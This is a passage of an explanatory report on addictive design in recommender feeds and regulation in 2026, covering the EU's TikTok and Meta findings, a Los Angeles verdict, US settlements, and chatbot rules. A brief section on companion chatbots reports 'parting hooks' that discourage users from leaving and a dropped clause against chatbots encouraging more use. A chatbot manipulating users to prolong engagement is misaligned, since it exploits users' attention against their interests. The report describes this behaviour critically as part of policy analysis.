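The third user responds most strongly to recommendations and gets the most breaks. He ends up asking for content a third more often and seeing a third less of it. Whether that is good for him depends on how much of a burden the requests are. For example, someone who used to read the news once in the evening and now picks up his phone all day may not be better off, even if he reads fewer articles.

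The software's goal is still long-term engagement, which Saig and Rosenfeld define as the number of interactions over a long period. It never suggests a break to the first user, even if he were losing sleep, because a break wouldn't bring him back more often. The researchers argue that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected. That may be true for people who tire of a feed and leave, but the connection is weaker for someone attached to a product that does him little good, because his interest may recover after every break.

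The researchers tested the system on 1,000 simulated users whose tastes came from real film ratings. It raised long-term engagement by 6.0% compared with never suggesting a break. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold raised it by 5.7%, but only with the best threshold, chosen in hindsight, and a slightly lower threshold made things worse. The simulated users behaved according to a version of the researchers' own model, and no published test has tried these breaks on real people. A company that adopted the method could say it encourages breaks while using them to increase visits.

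### Who uses the tools, and what they leave unchanged

The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a review for European policymakers, covers what researchers know about how well different policy measures work, including points of debate and large gaps in the evidence. The experiments on limits, autoplay and friction used different people, apps and outcomes, so their results can't be used to rank the tools exactly. They suggest that tools work better when they change the default or when users choose them than when they only give information that users can swipe away.

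Few people use tools that they have to opt into. When Allcott and colleagues first surveyed their participants, only 5% used an app to limit their phone use, although many more used limits once a researcher had shown them how. In a survey of 109 people in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (Sarker, Dey and Mukta, 2025), 19.3% said they wouldn't use any limiting app, because they found such apps annoying or didn't want restrictions. Some of them may be content with how they use their phones. *Before You Scroll Again* says that people also tend to abandon self-tracking tools that don't adapt when their circumstances or goals change.

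A default reaches everyone, including people who had no problem. Turning autoplay off by default barely inconveniences them, since a viewer who wants another episode only has to press a button. A lockout that nobody can override would do more harm, for instance to someone who uses Facebook to organise a relative's care. That harm matters more when a government imposes the limit through a settlement than when people choose the tool themselves.

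People can also spend the time they save on one app on another. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, more than half of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, and perhaps another four minutes went to the same services on other devices. Total screen time may have fallen by as little as six minutes a day. The limits may still have helped, because people had set tighter ones on the apps they most regretted using, and half an hour of messaging may be better than half an hour of Facebook. The payment caused no such shift. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, but the payment may have given people a reason to rethink their habits.

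None of these tools changes how the software ranks content. Saig and Rosenfeld's system adds breaks to an existing recommendation method without changing it. With a one-hour limit, a feed tuned for minutes watched will still fill the hour with whatever is hardest to leave, and the person has to resist it again when the limit arrives. Other designs change the app itself. SwitchTube, an experimental version of YouTube, lets users switch at any time between a "Focus Mode" that hides recommendations and an "Explore Mode" that shows them. In 13 design sessions, Lukoff and colleagues found that people prefer interfaces with more control when they come to YouTube for something specific, which suggests that the same person may want either mode at different times.

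A company that judges new features by engagement also has a reason to keep its own time-limit tools weak, because a limit that works lowers engagement and so fails the test. It could avoid this by capping the metric at the limit each user chooses. If a user set a 45-minute limit, the company would count only her first 45 minutes, so a change that led her to snooze the limit would no longer look like a success. The company wouldn't have to guess how much time is enough for her, but it would gain from persuading her to set a higher limit.

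## Laws, verdicts and settlements on addictive design

Companies have little reason to limit their users' time voluntarily, but in 2026 regulators and courts pressed them harder to do it. The European Union told TikTok and Meta to change their feeds, a Los Angeles jury awarded damages to a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had harmed her, and American states obtained settlements that restrict teenagers' use. Some of these measures would change the metric a feed uses for ranking, while others change the interface or limit the time a person may spend.

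### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. At least once a year, Article 34 requires these services to assess the "systemic risks" created by their design, including the design of their recommender systems. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Under Article 35, the services must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

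Because the Act doesn't ban infinite scroll or limit hours of use, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, has to show that a company overlooked a risk or that its measures against it don't work. The Commission first issues preliminary findings. The company can then read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion. If the Commission still thinks the company broke the law, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company can also end a case by offering commitments that the Commission accepts and makes binding.

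### Scrolling, autoplay and notifications

The European Commission issued the first preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommendations. It said a constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode", much like the impulsive self in the two-selves model. It also said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night.

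According to The Journal, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that TikTok was by far the most used platform after midnight among children aged 13 to 18, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. These figures make it hard to defend a risk assessment that ignores night-time use. They don't establish that the app keeps children awake, since some may open it because they can't sleep.

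The Commission also considered TikTok's existing tools too weak, because users can easily dismiss the time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll "over time", add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every means available, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

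On 10 July the European Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' night-time use and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss even the time tools that Meta had switched on for them by default. Officials thought the tips and links on Meta's separate "safety centre" page did too little to reduce the risk.

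The Commission suggested more specific remedies for Meta, which were to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Adults could still switch autoplay and infinite scroll back on. The Commission didn't say which engagement signals Meta should give up, or how to judge whether its recommender had become less dependent on them.

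### Viewing time as a ranking signal

The European Commission was more precise in its preliminary findings on TikTok's "For You" feed, published on 6 November 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect": the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

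Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains the Commission's reasoning in more detail. If a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the software treats this as interest and recommends more. The Commission fears that repeated exposure could worsen anxiety, body dissatisfaction and existing eating disorders. TikTok tries to vary its recommendations, but the Commission thinks this doesn't reduce similar videos enough. Pressing "not interested" may not help either, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to these requests.

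An invented formula shows how that can happen. Suppose the feed scores each video as

score = seconds/10 + k × e,

where "seconds" is the predicted viewing time, e is the user's explicit preference for the topic, from −1 to 1, and k is the weight on that preference. A woman has pressed "not interested" on dieting videos, so e is −1 for those. She has chosen to follow a potter, which gives pottery videos an e of 0.5. The model predicts that she will watch the next pottery clip for 12 seconds.

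| Ranking rule | Dieting clip | Pottery clip | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, dieting clip holds her for 30 seconds | 2.0 | 1.7 | Dieting |
| k = 2, dieting clip holds her for 30 seconds | 1.0 | 2.2 | Pottery |
| k = 2, dieting clip holds her for 60 seconds | 4.0 | 2.2 | Dieting |
| k = 1, viewing time removed | −1.0 | 0.5 | Pottery |

Doubling the weight on her stated preference solves the problem only until the feed finds a dieting clip that she is predicted to watch for longer, because her "no" can't go below −1 but predicted viewing time can keep growing. Without viewing time in the formula, a clip no longer scores higher for holding her attention.

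The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm and controls that are easier to find. A senior official acknowledged that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The official said the February findings had focused on features such as notifications, while the new ones were about the algorithm itself.

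Without viewing time, TikTok's software would have to learn from much rarer actions, and feeds might fit people's tastes less well. TikTok starts each video automatically, so how long a person watches is the only response that every viewer gives to every video. The misleading thumbnails that led YouTube to move away from ranking by clicks would matter less on TikTok, where people don't have to click to start the next video, but creators could still beg for likes.

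It also isn't obvious what counts as viewing time. Someone who swipes a video away after one second has fairly clearly rejected it, and a feed that ignored this would annoy people. But if TikTok may still count quick swipes as rejections, it could end up predicting viewing time indirectly. A final decision would need to settle whether quick swipes count as viewing time.

The proposal covers only the ranking formula. TikTok could remove viewing time from the formula and still judge each new version of the feed by total minutes watched, so the Commission would also have to look at the company's targets and launch decisions. The regular tests the Commission wants could help if they measured how often people see harmful material after asking not to see it.

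The November findings also address a different harm from the earlier ones. Infinite scroll is a problem of total quantity, whereas a rabbit hole is too much of one kind of video. A feed could follow everyone's stated preferences perfectly and still have no end. Stated preferences are also not always safe, because a person with an eating disorder may ask for more dieting videos. In the Twitter experiments, ranking by stated preference also showed users fewer posts from political opponents.

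TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement to the Associated Press (Los Angeles Times, *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos*). It said users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok could support this claim by publishing how much a user's feed changes after she presses "not interested". Clubic's *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* notes that users can also reset their feed in the settings, an option the Commission doesn't discuss in its findings. After a reset, though, TikTok starts learning again from what they watch.

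### The feed that almost nobody chooses

Article 38 of the DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. An unnamed EU official told POLITICO that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose it, but didn't explain the period or the method of counting. Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”* and Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026) both took the figure from POLITICO, so the official is its only source.

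Even if the number is right, it doesn't show that 99.8% of users have considered the alternative and rejected it. When Meta hid like counts by default, far more people left them hidden than chose to hide them when it was optional. The non-personalised feed may also be poor. A person who wants fewer dieting videos may still want pottery videos, but the law gives her a choice between a feed that uses her behaviour and one that uses no profile. Better explicit controls would give her something in between. The official quoted by Mediafax said that "not interested" should have a real meaning, and that the old pattern of recommendations shouldn't return afterwards.

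### How far the European cases have got

By mid-November 2026 all three cases were still at the preliminary stage. The maximum fine is 6% of annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, an article for The Next Web, puts Meta's 2025 turnover at roughly $201 billion, so its fine could reach about $12 billion. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for 2025 sales of up to $186 billion, which would put its maximum at about $11 billion. Any fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so it could be lower.

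The Commission has now accused TikTok five times of breaking the DSA, without fining it. The other cases concern researchers' access to data, the protection of minors and advertising transparency, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. The advertising case ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok. The feed case could end the same way, and a commitment to change the ranking would probably help users more than a fine. Hindustan Times' *TikTok faces EU charges over 'rabbit hole' algorithm* cites a Reuters report that a fine could come in 2027.

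Some lawyers doubt that the Commission's demands have a firm basis in the Act. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an article on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and their importance mainly strategic and symbolic. A demand to switch off autoplay is hard to derive from a duty to reduce risk, because the Act leaves companies some freedom in how they reduce it. Meta could argue that a better break reminder would be enough, but it would then need evidence that its reminder works, and such reminders have a poor record.

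In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) draws on Amnesty International's research and welcomes the case against TikTok, but calls slow enforcement the Act's great weakness. Companies write their own risk reports, and regulators must then prove that the reports are inadequate without having first set clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

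### A verdict in Los Angeles

The American cases have mostly been about whether companies should pay for past harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court documents as K.G.M., who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, for a total of $6 million. TikTok had settled before the trial.

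Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their products negligently and failed to warn users of the danger. They focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

The verdict didn't require either company to change anything, and Meta's share of the total, $4.2 million, is about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. The pressure comes from thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 other people won the same amount from Meta, it would owe them $8.4 billion. A company facing that risk may prefer to settle and accept some rules about design.

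### Settlements with American states

Meta settled with the states in August 2026, and TikTok settled with Alabama in September. TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times. The settlements' design terms include a two-hour daily limit, pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, a block at night and a non-personalised feed.

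The two-hour limit can lower average use a good deal, even though teenagers in TikTok's own test averaged less than two hours a day without the 60-minute prompt. The limit mainly affects heavy users. Suppose five teenagers spend 20, 40, 80, 130 and 270 minutes a day on an app, an average of 108. A strict two-hour limit would cut the last two to 120 minutes each and the average to 76. That 30% drop, most of it from the heaviest user, is far more than TikTok's prompt achieved.

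The effect of a daily limit depends on how strict it is. If teenagers can enter a passcode and carry on, the 270-minute user probably will. She may also avoid the limit by opening a second account with a false age or moving to another app. A night-time block protects sleep directly, which a daily limit doesn't, because someone with a two-hour allowance could save all of it for midnight.

The first pause comes at 15 minutes, much earlier than TikTok's old prompt, so a person may still remember why she opened the app. But people could also start tapping through three short interruptions in ninety minutes out of habit. The companies could test this by varying the length of the pause, and publish how many teenagers stop at each one.

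Of these terms, only the non-personalised feed changes the ranking. The European figure suggests that very few teenagers will use it if they have to switch it on themselves.

### Reminders and engagement rules for chatbots

Lawmakers have also begun to regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

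According to OpenAI's figures, few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, so if the law covers ChatGPT, very few of them would see the three-hour notice. Someone who has ten separate twenty-minute conversations in an evening might never see it.

An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. That clause might have covered the parting hooks in the goodbye experiments, but legislators removed it before passing the bill. The clause would have been difficult to apply because a good answer also encourages people to come back. A narrower ban on discouraging people from leaving would be easier to enforce, since an inspector could test a chatbot by saying goodbye and reading its reply.

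In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of its 2026 rules on human-like AI services. The draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. It also prohibited companies from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and required emotional companionship services to let users leave easily. The rule on design goals comes closer than a reminder to regulating the metric that companies optimize. But a company can pursue longer conversations without naming dependence as a goal, so regulators would need to look at what its reward models predict and which results it uses to decide on a launch.

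### What each measure changes

| Measure | What it changes | Who it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop ranking by viewing time, rely more on explicit preferences (EU, TikTok) | Metric | All users | Suggested in preliminary findings |
| Make the recommender less engagement-oriented (EU, Meta) | Metric | All users | Suggested in preliminary findings |
| Offer a feed without profiling (DSA) | Metric, for those who choose it | All users | Law |
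| Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default (EU, Meta) | Interface | All users | Suggested in preliminary findings |
| Pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes (US settlements) | Interface | Teenagers | Settlement |
| Break notice every three hours (California) | Interface | Known minors using companion chatbots | Law |
| Two-hour limit and night-time block (US settlements) | Time allowed | Teenagers | Settlement |

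The measures that would change the ranking for everyone are the least certain to take effect. Those already binding mostly add interruptions or limit time, but still let platforms fill the permitted time with whatever is hardest to stop watching.

### Is a ranking formula speech?

In the United States, companies can argue that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, as it is for a newspaper editor. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treating a platform's decisions under its own content standards as protected speech. But the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, regardless of any content standards. A company therefore weakens its claim to be an editor when it insists that its feed simply gives people what they watch.

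California's SB 976 restricts feeds personalised with a minor's data unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works. The court did block a provision that hid like counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and TikTok have also sued to block a California law on young people's social media, according to a headline in Hindustan Times.

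The objection is stronger against some measures than others. A rule against using viewing time to rank videos applies equally to every subject, so it doesn't favour any message. A rule that demoted videos about sadness would be much closer to censorship, and could hide videos that help people recover. A two-hour limit doesn't single out any opinion, but it stops a teenager who reaches it from reading or posting anything for the rest of the day. Switching off autoplay by default interferes least, because everything stays available.

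Critics of the Los Angeles verdict also say that design can't be separated from content, since nobody would scroll endlessly through videos of drying paint. The two-selves model partly supports them, because some of the pull in it comes from the items themselves. But design can also have an effect of its own, since switching off autoplay in the Netflix experiment reduced viewing even though the catalogue stayed the same.

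### How much proof of harm is enough?

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming one person. Meta blamed difficulties in her home life. A jury can reasonably weigh such evidence about an individual, but its verdict doesn't show how many other users the same features have harmed, or whether those features harm the average user.

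The experiments on autoplay and time limits support the claim that changing the design reduces use, but offer much less evidence that this improves mental health. According to Dittmer, Amnesty's research found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Such tests show that this can happen, but not how many children it happens to or how they fare afterwards.

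European law requires less proof. A platform must assess foreseeable risks as well as proven harm, so the Commission can fault TikTok for ignoring night-time use without showing that any particular child became ill as a result. This seems reasonable because the company holds the data and can run the experiments. The argument is less persuasive for drastic remedies. Before ordering TikTok to stop using viewing time in recommendations for every user in Europe, the Commission could ask it to do so for a random 1% and measure sleep, mood, complaints and how often people see videos they have rejected. TikTok would have to let independent researchers check the results.

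### Why only minors?

American settlements and California's chatbot rule focus on young people, and the EU plans to go further. AFP reports that it wants to ban children under 13 from social media and allow only limited, supervised access until 15. It makes sense to treat children differently because they have less practice at controlling themselves, their parents can't watch every session, and a strict limit that would be paternalistic for an adult may be ordinary care for a twelve-year-old.

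But most of the experiments on self-control, parting messages and friendly chatbots studied adults. The Commission's November findings mention vulnerable adults alongside minors, and a feed that keeps recommending dieting videos can also harm adults. Rules for minors also require companies to check users' ages, which can mean collecting identity documents or face scans from everyone. Dittmer argues that governments turning to bans for teenagers are regulating children instead of companies.

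A law could set stricter measures for children and still protect adults. A night-time block suits a thirteen-year-old better than a nurse coming off a late shift. Turning autoplay off by default or providing a "not interested" button that works would restrict neither of them, and the Commission has proposed both for users of all ages.
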